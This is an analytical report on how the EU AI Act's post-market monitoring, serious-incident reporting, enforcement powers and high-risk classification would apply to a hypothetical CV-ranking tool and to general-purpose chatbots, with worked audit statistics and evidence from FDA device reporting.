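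An audit can also show which assumption was wrong. Suppose the specialists find four more severe errors that recruiters noticed in time. The tool then made 12 severe errors in 20,000 rankings, a rate of 0.06% instead of the assumed 0.1%, and recruiters caught a third of them instead of a tenth. The share caught is very uncertain, because with only 12 cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

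The total can hide a problem in one group. If 1,000 of the audited applicants are disabled and three of the eight failures affect them, their failure rate is 0.3%. Among 10,000 disabled applicants a year, that would be 30 people, with an interval from 6 to 88. Even the lower end is above a limit of 1 in 5,000, which allows only two, so the provider has to act for this group although the overall risk is smaller than it expected.

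At five minutes per CV, the audit takes almost 1,700 hours. The provider can avoid most of this work because severe failures in this sense occur only in the bottom tenth of the ranking. A random sample of 2,000 CVs from that tenth should contain about as many severe failures as 20,000 from the whole ranking. Sampling only the bottom tenth would miss other mistakes, such as ranking a good candidate just below the shortlist, so the provider should add a smaller sample from the rest.

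Complaints can greatly undercount cases. If one affected person in twenty complains, the provider hears of only four cases out of 80. It can't correct for this by multiplying its complaints by twenty unless it has also done an audit, because otherwise it doesn't know what share of affected people complain. Eight complaints the following year wouldn't prove that the tool had become worse, because a newspaper article might have encouraged more people to complain.

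Complaints can still reveal kinds of failure that the auditors did not think of. The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard, CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), defines a complaint as a statement claiming that a system breaks the rules or has caused harm. Under this definition, an applicant who writes that the tool ignored her foreign degree has made a complaint even if she cannot prove it.

### What data from use leave out

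Four complaints are a much higher rate if the tool has ranked 5,000 people than if it has ranked 200,000. A provider whose customers run the tool on their own computers may not know how many people it has ranked, so it should collect this number from every deployer, including those that report no problems.

Many people never complain because they do not know that anything went wrong. Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when the systems make, or help make, decisions about them, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. But an applicant cannot learn from a notice in a job advertisement that the tool ranked her near the bottom because of an illness. People who do complain are also likely to have more time, confidence or legal help than those who do not.

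Employers often don't know which applicants are disabled or belong to an ethnic minority, so nobody can calculate error rates for these groups. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows providers, and also deployers of high-risk systems, to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, but doesn't oblige deployers to look for it. The processing must be strictly necessary, other data (including synthetic or anonymised data) must be insufficient, and the sensitive data must not go to other parties. This last condition protects applicants but makes monitoring harder. A council could find that the tool makes more errors with disabled applicants, but could not send their records to the provider, which has to repair the tool. It could presumably send totals that don't identify anyone.

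The tool can also get worse without anyone changing it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens: covariate shift, where the population changes, and concept drift, where the relationship between people's characteristics and the outcome changes.

For an example of covariate shift, suppose the tool severely fails 0.22% of applicants with a career break and 0.02% of the others. If the share of applicants with a break rises from 10% to 20%, the number of failures rises by half:

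| | Applicants with a break | Failures among them | Failures among the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20,000 | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| Second year | 40,000 | 88 | 32 | 120 |

A second audit of 20,000 random decisions would find about 12 failures instead of eight. But even if nothing had changed, about one audit in nine would find 12 or more by chance, so the provider could easily dismiss the increase. The logs would show much sooner that the share of CVs with career breaks had doubled. They are less helpful with concept drift, because the CVs may look the same as before. If a change in the law makes worthless a certificate that the tool scores highly, the provider will notice only when someone reassesses recent CVs.

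The tool also affects which outcomes the provider can learn from. An employer sees how well the people it hired do their jobs, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Every new employee could be excellent even if the tool was wrongly excluding hundreds of others. Retraining the tool on recruiters' decisions can make the problem worse, because those decisions partly follow the tool's rankings. To test whether the ranking predicts anything useful, an employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants from the bottom of the list. This would not replace the audit, since 200 such interviews would on average include fewer than one severe failure.

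### What monitoring of medical devices has shown

There are no results yet from monitoring under the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on AI medical devices for years. Manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE.

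Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one per device. Two product types, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. They attribute more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but this is inconsistent with their own breakdown, in which the four largest product types account for only 82%. On either figure, most of the devices had few reports or none. These devices may have been safe or little used, or their users may not have reported problems. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two most reported products are bad, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

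All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Two reports recorded a death, but according to their descriptions neither death was connected to the device. The form has only three categories (death, injury and malfunction), which are a poor fit for a device that works well on average but worse for one ethnic group.

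*From model failure to system harm*, a review of the safety of AI in healthcare, cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. These are percentages of reports, not of patients, and the review concludes that such data give no reliable estimate of how often harm occurs.

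The review also cites a 2026 study in which 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled. Recalls are easier to count than injuries, but a low rate may partly reflect how recently the devices came onto the market. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, for example, covers devices approved up to 31 August 2024 and reports published up to the same day, so the newest devices had no time to accumulate reports.

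The American evidence applies only indirectly to Article 72, because MAUDE relies mostly on submitted reports, while the Act requires providers to collect data actively. It is still strong evidence against relying on a complaints address alone. Under-reporting is likely to be worse for CV tools than for the glucose monitor, because rejected applicants have nothing to compare the ranking with, while the monitor's users can check a strange reading against how they feel or another test.

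### Returning the findings to risk management

Article 9(2)(c), as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to evaluate "other risks possibly arising" from the analysis of its monitoring data. The provider must also correct its old estimates because risk management under Article 9 is continuous, even though point (c) alone covers only risks that the provider had not identified before. The draft standard *AI Risk Management* has a separate clause on collecting information before and after release, reviewing it and acting on it.

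The provider of the CV tool would replace its assumptions about errors and human oversight with the rates from the audit, then compare the new risk estimate with its acceptability criteria. Because the tool exceeds the limit for disabled applicants, the provider needs another measure, such as retraining the model or making recruiters review more of the low-ranked CVs.

The provider should decide in advance which results require action, as with the test thresholds, and record them in the monitoring plan. For example, it might investigate when a group's estimated failure rate exceeds the limit, and change the tool if the lower end of the interval exceeds it too. For small groups the plan also needs a rule that doesn't depend on statistics, because a single well-documented case may reveal a fault that the provider can fix immediately.

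### When a change requires a new conformity assessment

If the provider retrains the tool, it must decide whether the change is a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will keep using it.

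Schnurr discusses a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. His paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, which have an interest in being able to update their products easily. Most of his examples show how unclear the boundary is:

| Change to the retailer's tool | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Rating current staff for promotion, using attendance data and a new video analysis | Likely, because the purpose, data and functions all change |
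| Ranking applicants for all jobs, not only entry-level ones | Unclear, because recruitment remains the listed use |
| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Depends on whether the provider planned it and how performance changes |
| Lowering the shortlist cut-off in the settings | Unclear, because the risk can change although the software does not |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on whether the initial assessment covered it |

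The second case should usually count as a substantial modification. The provider assessed the tool for entry-level jobs, and testing it on applicants for shop work gives little evidence of how it ranks accountants. The fourth case usually should not count, provided that the initial assessment covered the whole range of settings. A provider that lets customers move the cut-off can hardly claim that it did not foresee the change.

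It is also uncertain whether an improvement can be a substantial modification. The definition covers changes that affect compliance, without specifying that they must make it worse. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes*, the preamble goes further and includes changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Taken literally, this wording would discourage providers from repairing faults they discover through monitoring. Schnurr points to the Commission's general guide to product rules, the *Blue Guide*, whose criteria include whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. These criteria suit repairs better. Retraining the CV tool on more CVs with career breaks should not need a new assessment if tests show fewer errors in every group and no new type of error. Even when a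 new assessment is needed, the *Blue Guide* lets a manufacturer reuse earlier tests for anything the change does not affect.

Article 43(4) of the Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes an exception for changes planned in advance, expressly including changes to systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must have determined the changes "to the high-risk AI system and its performance" at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Because this covers performance, a statement such as "we will retrain the model regularly" is not enough. The provider of the CV tool could instead specify that it will retrain every month on the same kind of applications, repeat the same tests, and release the new version only if the failure rates stay within stated limits.

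Those limits should be relative to the version the provider originally assessed. If each monthly update may increase the failure rate by 5% over the previous version, the rate can grow by 80% in a year (1.05^12 ≈ 1.80) without any update breaking the rule. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan lets them avoid later assessments, but they should have to test the tool across everything the plan permits.

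Software updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new software versions. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on post-market monitoring, according to a document on IPEX, a platform where parliaments in the EU exchange information. Schnurr suggests that such guidance list changes that do and do not qualify as substantial modifications, as existing guidance on medical devices does.

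A deployer can also make a substantial modification, which makes it the provider of the modified system. If the council retrains the CV tool to choose staff for redundancy, it must carry out the new conformity assessment and take over the monitoring. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must give the council sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The information would include the audit's finding about disabled applicants, which the council needs before it uses the tool on its own staff.

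## Serious incidents and the powers of authorities

If the audit of the CV tool is right, severe errors that nobody corrects deprive about 80 applicants a year of a fair chance of a job, and about 30 of them are disabled. The provider has to correct the tool and may also have to tell an authority, which can then give orders of its own. Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents, and Articles 79 to 82 cover AI systems that present a risk. These articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but like the monitoring duty, they will have little effect on high-risk systems until the classification rules apply.

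### The four kinds of serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- (a) a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights; or
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

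Risk combines probability and severity, but the definition of a serious incident depends on severity alone. Suppose one AI system misjudges one emergency call in ten, but dispatchers have noticed every error in time. Another misjudges one call in a million, and a caller dies. Only the second system's provider has to report a serious incident, although the first system may be more dangerous to the next caller. The advantage is that a provider cannot avoid reporting a death by arguing that it was extremely unlikely.

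Probability matters only in deciding whether the system caused the incident. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the two, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, the provider must report even if it only suspects a link.

### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to explain these terms. On 26 September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template, and asked for examples of how the duty to report incidents interacts with other reporting rules (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

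Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred in its concrete form without the incident. The cause can be indirect. For example, a system may misread a medical image, leading a doctor who relies on the result to give the wrong treatment. Or a recruitment system may discard highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then considers only the remaining applications. The provider therefore cannot avoid reporting an incident merely because a human made the final decision. The draft excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users, but not harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

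| Result | What the draft would count | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Death | | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | A hospital stay, a life-threatening illness, or a mental illness that prevents significant life activities | 15 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | A destroyed power substation that takes years to replace, or patient records that nobody can restore | 2 days |
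| Infringement of fundamental rights obligations | A credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that people can no longer use for its purpose, or contaminated soil | 15 days |

The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions of critical infrastructure. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity for two days and engineers then restored it, the provider might not have to report the outage unless someone had died or another of the four results had followed.

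The third kind of serious incident is the hardest to define, because Article 3(49)(c) does not require the infringement to be serious. Read literally, it could cover a malfunction that makes an employer answer one applicant's request for data a day late. The European Commission wants to prevent large numbers of such reports, so under its draft, providers would report only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights "on a large scale".

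The draft's requirement that a violation be serious is reasonable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose framework the Commission tries to follow, also requires a serious violation or breach in its definition of a serious AI incident. But neither the OECD's definition nor the Act requires the violation to be on a large scale, as the draft does. Under the draft, a provider might not have to report that its face recognition system led the police to jail one innocent man for a week. The scale requirement also fits badly with one of the draft's own examples of indirect harm, in which a credit scoring system wrongly labels one person unreliable and a lender refuses the loan.

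It is also unclear whether errors that the provider expected count as incidents. The European Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as the technical documentation states. If the provider of the CV tool had documented a rate of 1 severe failure in 5,000 applicants and the tool stayed within it, the provider could argue that nothing had deviated from the plan. Yet the draft also lists misclassifications as examples of incidents, and each severe failure is a misclassification. The final text should make clear that accepting a risk does not exempt the provider from reporting the resulting harm.

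During the consultation, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the undefined and vague terms in Article 3(49), which make it difficult to build reporting procedures. *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) expands on the answers that the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, gave in the consultation form, because the form's character limit was extremely low.

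The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted that the Commission had still not published one, and it appears not to have done so by early December. The final version may differ from the draft, so a provider would be unwise to design its procedures around the draft's large-scale condition.

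### Deadlines and the provider's investigation

*Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A provider that is sure of the cause on the third day must not wait until the fifteenth. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

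The words about the deployer could shorten the deadline. Suppose an emergency service learns on 1 March that a caller died after its AI system rated the call as minor, and tells the provider on 9 March. The provider must report by 11 March if the ten days run from when the deployer learned of the death, but by 19 March if they run from when the provider did. The second reading is more likely. Under Article 26, a deployer must immediately inform the provider of a serious incident, and then the authority, but it takes over the duties in Article 73 only if it cannot reach the provider. "Where applicable" probably refers to that case. A cautious provider would still require its customers to tell it about deaths within a day.

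After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk of the incident and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's examples of such changes are software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files. If a provider retrains a CV tool every month, a routine update could replace the version that caused the harm. Article 73 does not require the provider to wait for permission, so it can keep a copy of the old model and its logs, inform the authority and then repair the tool.

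Providers of medical devices, and of Annex III systems covered by equivalent reporting duties in other EU laws, report only the infringements in Article 3(49)(c) under the AI Act. This limit avoids duplicate reports. For example, if an insulin pump with AI gives a patient a dangerous dose, its manufacturer reports the injury under the medical device rules. If the same fault mostly affects patients of one ethnic origin, the manufacturer may also have to report discrimination under the AI Act, possibly to a different authority. In that case, the two authorities would have to share information to understand the whole failure.

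### An incident spread over thousands of decisions

Unlike a death, discrimination by a CV tool may have no specific date. Suppose a tool screens 200,000 applicants a year, of whom 10,000 are over 55. Comparable younger applicants have a 10% chance of an interview, but the tool reduces the older applicants' chance to 9%. In a year, 100 people miss an interview because of their age. Another 9,000 older applicants would have been rejected anyway, and no individual rejection shows whether age was the reason.

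| Time in use | Applicants over 55 | Interviews without the bias | Interviews with the bias | Chance of so few interviews if the tool were fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 833 | 83 | 75 | About 18% |
| 6 months | 5,000 | 500 | 450 | About 1% |
| 12 months | 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | Less than 0.05% |

After a month, the provider could reasonably attribute the difference to chance, but after six months it would have good reason to suspect the tool. Unless the employers can justify the difference, they are breaking EU law against age discrimination, and the tool has indirectly led to the infringement.

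The incident could be said to have occurred when the tool first ranked someone lower because of age, when it had harmed enough people to count as "large scale", or when the pattern first appeared in the figures. The first answer is best for the people affected, since the first lost interview is as unlawful as the hundredth. It makes sense to treat the whole period as one continuing incident that ends when the provider corrects the tool. Under a similar rule in the Omnibus for fines by the AI Office, the five-year limitation period for a continuing infringement starts when the infringement ends.

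The reporting deadline causes fewer difficulties because the provider would have to report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, not of the incident itself. In this example, the provider could become aware after six months, when deployers that keep logs for only the minimum period will be about to delete their earliest logs.

But a deadline that starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident favours a provider that never compares age groups. Such a provider may well breach its duty to monitor the tool actively, but an authority would first have to discover that it hadn't made the comparison. The final guidance could treat a provider as aware from the day its monitoring plan should have produced the figures.

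If the tool discriminates in three member states at the same time, the case may also be a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several countries. The provider then has two days to report it. The Act's definition of a widespread infringement includes acts that are only "likely" to cause harm, but the European Commission would apply the two-day deadline only if the case is also a serious incident. Under that reading, harm that has not yet happened does not trigger a report under Article 73.

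### Near misses, slow harm and the fear of too many reports

Leaving out near misses means authorities learn about some dangers late. If one in 50 misjudged emergency calls leads to serious harm, the first report will arrive after 50 errors on average. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of an incident that includes events that could have caused harm but did not, in line with safety research. The paper acknowledges that this definition may not be usable as it stands, and reports no consensus on what an AI incident is as of July 2025.

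Other EU rules require broader reporting than Article 73. Under the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, operators of essential services must report incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption. Reports about the most capable general-purpose models also include data on near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Harm that builds up gradually can also fall outside Article 73 if no single event is serious. A tutoring program that discourages weaker pupils a little every day might never cause a diagnosable illness or a clear breach of law, even if thousands leave school earlier as a result.

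The fear of too many reports is justified, though. At the rates found in the audit, the CV tool makes 120 severe errors a year, of which recruiters catch 40. If the provider had to report every one, it would file a report about every three days for this product alone. Authorities might then miss the important ones. American experience with medical devices also suggests that many reports would lack basic facts such as the date.

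Reporting trends would work better than reporting every near miss. Under Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. Under a similar rule for AI, the provider of the CV tool would report the falling interview rate of older applicants without sending 100 separate forms. Lawmakers would have to add this duty to the Act, but the Commission could already include trend figures in its voluntary template for monitoring plans.

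### Corrective action by the provider

Article 20 partly fills the gap. Even if no one has been harmed, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

If the provider learns that the system "presents a risk" within the meaning of Article 79, it must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. The Act takes this term from EU product law, where it refers to a product that could harm people to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. The probability of harm therefore matters again. The provider of the system that misjudges one emergency call in ten would very likely have to inform the authority under Article 20, even though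 no one has died.

Article 20 is of limited use as an early warning because the provider is the first to judge the risk. A provider that has just declared its residual risk acceptable will not readily conclude that the same risk is unacceptable. The provider must also tell the authority about "the nature of the non-compliance", which suggests that lawmakers mainly had non-compliant systems in mind.

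### What an authority can order

An authority that receives a report of a serious incident has seven days to take appropriate measures under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which can include a recall if the risk is serious. The authority must base its decision on the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur, so a very severe incident does not automatically lead to a ban. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it informs the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.

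An authority can also act without a report, for example after a rejected applicant complains under Article 85. If it has sufficient reason to believe that a system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. It can demand the documentation, the training and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code.

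If the system does not comply, the authority orders the provider or another responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days and can be shorter under other product laws. A provider could switch off a faulty function in that time, but could hardly collect new training data, retrain a CV tool and test it on 3,000 disabled applicants. It may therefore have to take the tool off the market while it works on a lasting solution.

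A provider that does nothing faces a provisional ban or recall in that country. The authority informs the other member states and the Commission, which have three months to object. If none objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If another country objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the country and the provider under the Article 81 safeguard procedure and decides within six months of the original notification. If it approves the measure, all member states must restrict the system. Otherwise, the first country must withdraw the measure.

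This procedure prevents a country from using safety as a pretext to keep a foreign competitor out of its market. But employers in other countries can usually keep using the tool during the dispute, so applicants in neighbouring countries may have different protection for half a year.

The Omnibus sets out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can inspect and seal business premises, order access to a system, and accept binding commitments from a company instead of finding an infringement. According to the text on EUR-Lex, it must publish its decisions on commitments and on non-compliance. A national authority that suspects an infringement by a company whose systems the Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

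The Omnibus also requires equality bodies and similar institutions to go through the market surveillance authority for information and documents under the Act. The authority obtains these from the provider or deployer where necessary. Equality bodies and similar institutions keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly. An equality body without such powers that is investigating a CV tool for discrimination will depend on how quickly the market surveillance authority responds.

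### Compliant systems that present a risk

Under Article 82, an authority can issue orders to a provider whose high-risk system complies with the Act. The authority must first evaluate the system and consult the relevant fundamental rights body. If it finds that the system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, it must require the provider to take all appropriate measures to remove that risk. The Commission then reviews whether the order is justified.

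A system could comply with the Act and still present an unacceptable risk in at least two ways, even though Article 9(5) requires the residual risk to be acceptable. The provider may have judged the risk soundly on the information available before release, and later evidence may show a greater danger. The risk may also fall outside Article 9 because the provider can do little about it, as when most employers in a region buy the same CV tool.

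Article 82 therefore lets a public authority overrule the provider's own assessment of the risk, subject to review by the courts. It also limits the value of harmonised standards, since a provider can follow one completely and still have to change its product. This is harsh on a careful provider, but without it, people would be exposed to a newly discovered danger until someone revised the standard or the law. An authority cannot fine a provider that complied with the Act and then follows the order, because the provider has committed no infringement.

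### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines:

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Omnibus extends the lower limit for the second and third rows to "small mid-caps", which are companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million. A provider with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million would therefore face a fine of at most €3 million for failing to manage its risks, down from €15 million. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a city council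 might pay nothing.

The €15 million limit applies to a list of duties that does not include the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73. Member states must still penalise a provider that fails to report, but they can set the amount themselves, so the penalty could be higher in one country than in another. The Omnibus, however, expressly lets the AI Office fine infringements that are not on the list. The Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses an inspection or ignores an order.

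### The national authorities in late 2026

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 had fully done so, according to the trade site Forkast. The Future of Privacy Forum found in July that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of their single points of contact. It also listed Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, subject to a final national decision. The two counts measure different things, but by either one, most member states lacked a complete system of supervision less than 18 months before the Annex III rules apply.

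In early August, Denmark had not yet designated its national supervisor and people there had no national route for complaints, according to the Danish newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026). Some countries are further ahead. Uuk reports that member states shared their experience of market surveillance on 18 November at a meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives coordinate how the Act is applied.

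The Commission is short of staff too. Its AI evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the pace and resourcing of enforcement had drawn criticism (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but does not specify staff numbers or a budget.

An authority with three inspectors could properly read a few dozen incident reports a year, but it could hardly repeat a provider's tests or search the provider's logs for signs of age discrimination. It would have to rely largely on the provider's investigation. Member states therefore need to hire statisticians and software engineers as well as lawyers before December 2027, when the first reports on recruitment tools could arrive.

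## Assessing systems that have no single purpose

The CV tool has one purpose, so its provider knows whom it can harm, which errors to count and what kind of CVs to test it on. A general chatbot can rank CVs too, but it can also assess a borrower, mark an essay or plan a birthday party. The high-risk rules still require a risk assessment that starts from an intended purpose.

Every part of that assessment depends on the purpose. A shortage of people with career breaks in the training data is a hazard when a chatbot ranks job applicants, but is irrelevant when it translates a recipe. The provider of the CV tool estimated a probability by drawing 3,000 CVs from the kind of applications it expected, but nobody can draw a random sample of everything people might ask a chatbot. One severe error in 5,000 answers may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations but not for doses of medicine.

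A provider could try to assess each high-risk use separately. Annex III has 25 entries in its eight areas. Putting the upper bound on the error rate at 0.1% would take 3,000 error-free test cases for each entry, or 75,000 in total. The provider would need many more to measure the error rate separately for disabled people or other groups.

### The model and the system built on it

A general-purpose AI model is the trained network itself, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini. It becomes an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a chat window, standing instructions or access to a database. The Act treats the two separately. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists both providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research, the Act regulates systems by their risks and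 models by their capabilities.

| | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | A language model that other companies can build into their software | Documentation under Article 53, whatever the model's use |
| General-purpose system | A chatbot for any task | The high-risk requirements, if its intended purpose includes a listed use |
| System with one purpose | A credit scoring tool that uses the language model | The high-risk requirements |

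Risk management under Article 9 therefore never applies to a model on its own, though makers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks under separate rules. Whether Article 9 applies to a general chatbot depends on what counts as the chatbot's intended purpose.

### The draft guidelines on general-purpose systems

In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission determines a system's intended purpose from everything the provider publishes about it, including instructions, contracts, usage policies, advertising and technical documentation. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Two days after the draft came out, Smith (2026) summarised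 the rule in the headline *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*.

Excluding a use in the terms of service does not keep a system from being high-risk if the provider's other materials promote that use. If a company's terms forbid using its chatbot for recruitment, but a video on its website shows a manager asking the chatbot for the five best candidates, the chatbot is high-risk. To avoid this, the company would have to describe the limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

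If it does, and a recruiter uses the chatbot to rank candidates anyway, that use alone does not make the chatbot high-risk. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

### Industry's objections and the case for the rule

By the time the consultation closed in July, business groups were warning that the draft could classify too many systems as high-risk, as Borak reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026). BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that the draft would "effectively eliminate" general-purpose systems as a category. A provider has to classify its system before release, when it does not yet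 know what customers will do with it, and it may have little control over or knowledge of their use afterwards. BSA would instead make the customer that chooses a high-risk use responsible for the resulting system. It also wants examples of sufficient contractual limits.

The Act gives BSA's position some support. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its materials, and a provider that never mentions credit scoring has arguably not specified that use. Article 25 also expressly covers general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until someone changes their purpose. But the draft still allows for such systems, because a provider can keep its product out of the high-risk category by consistently limiting its use.

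The argument for the rule is that companies often advertise high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention human resources, recruitment and public sector decisions in their marketing. Without the rule, a provider could use these examples to win customers, then pass all its duties on to them with one sentence in the contract. A small council might not realise it had taken on these duties, and it would know far less than the seller about how the chatbot works.

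This argument is convincing when the provider promotes a high-risk use, but weaker when the provider doesn't mention one. A company that sells "an assistant for all your writing" may never have thought of asylum decisions. Requiring it to assess that use would probably produce a superficial document or a long list of exclusions copied from Annex III. DLA Piper warns that the draft may make it hard for providers to exclude such uses. The final guidelines should therefore include the examples BSA asks for, such as a complete set of instructions, terms and advertising that keeps a general assistant out of the high-risk category.

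### A bank that builds credit scoring on a general chatbot

Suppose a bank takes a general chatbot, connects it to applicants' account data and writes instructions for judging whether they can repay a loan. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The European Commission's draft distinguishes this from other tasks that the same chatbot could easily do:

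| Task | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Labelling mortgage applicants "safe" or "risky" | Yes |
| Scoring people who want an electricity contract | Yes |
| Explaining the terms on a loan application form | No |
| Telling applicants how an answer may affect their chances | No, if separate from the bank's own assessment |
| Detecting forged income statements | No |
| Calculating an interest rate from an existing score | No, unless the same system also does the scoring |
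| Scoring people only for travel loans or premium credit cards | No, because these are not essential services |

If the chatbot's purpose includes labelling mortgage applicants, the whole system is high-risk, as William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains. But the European Commission would limit the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose, so the bank would not have to test how well the chatbot explains forms.

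*Who the provider is.* If the chatbot's maker has consistently excluded credit scoring, the bank changes the intended purpose by using it for that, and becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c). The bank is also the deployer, so it must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment too. It has both roles as well if it instead builds its own scoring software directly on the language model, because it then develops a new system for its own use.

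The answer may change if the maker sells the chatbot for every purpose. Under the draft, the chatbot is then already high-risk, so Article 25(1)(c) would not apply, because it covers only systems that were not high-risk before. The bank would become the provider only if it put its own name on the chatbot or modified it substantially. Connecting the account data and adding scoring rules could well be a substantial modification. But if a loan officer pastes an application into the chatbot and asks for a rating, the maker probably remains the provider, even though it knows nothing about this bank's borrowers. The rule meant to protect small customers would then also relieve a large bank of a provider's duties.

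The digital rights organisation CDT Europe has also asked the Commission to specify when deployers that change a system's purpose take over the provider's responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

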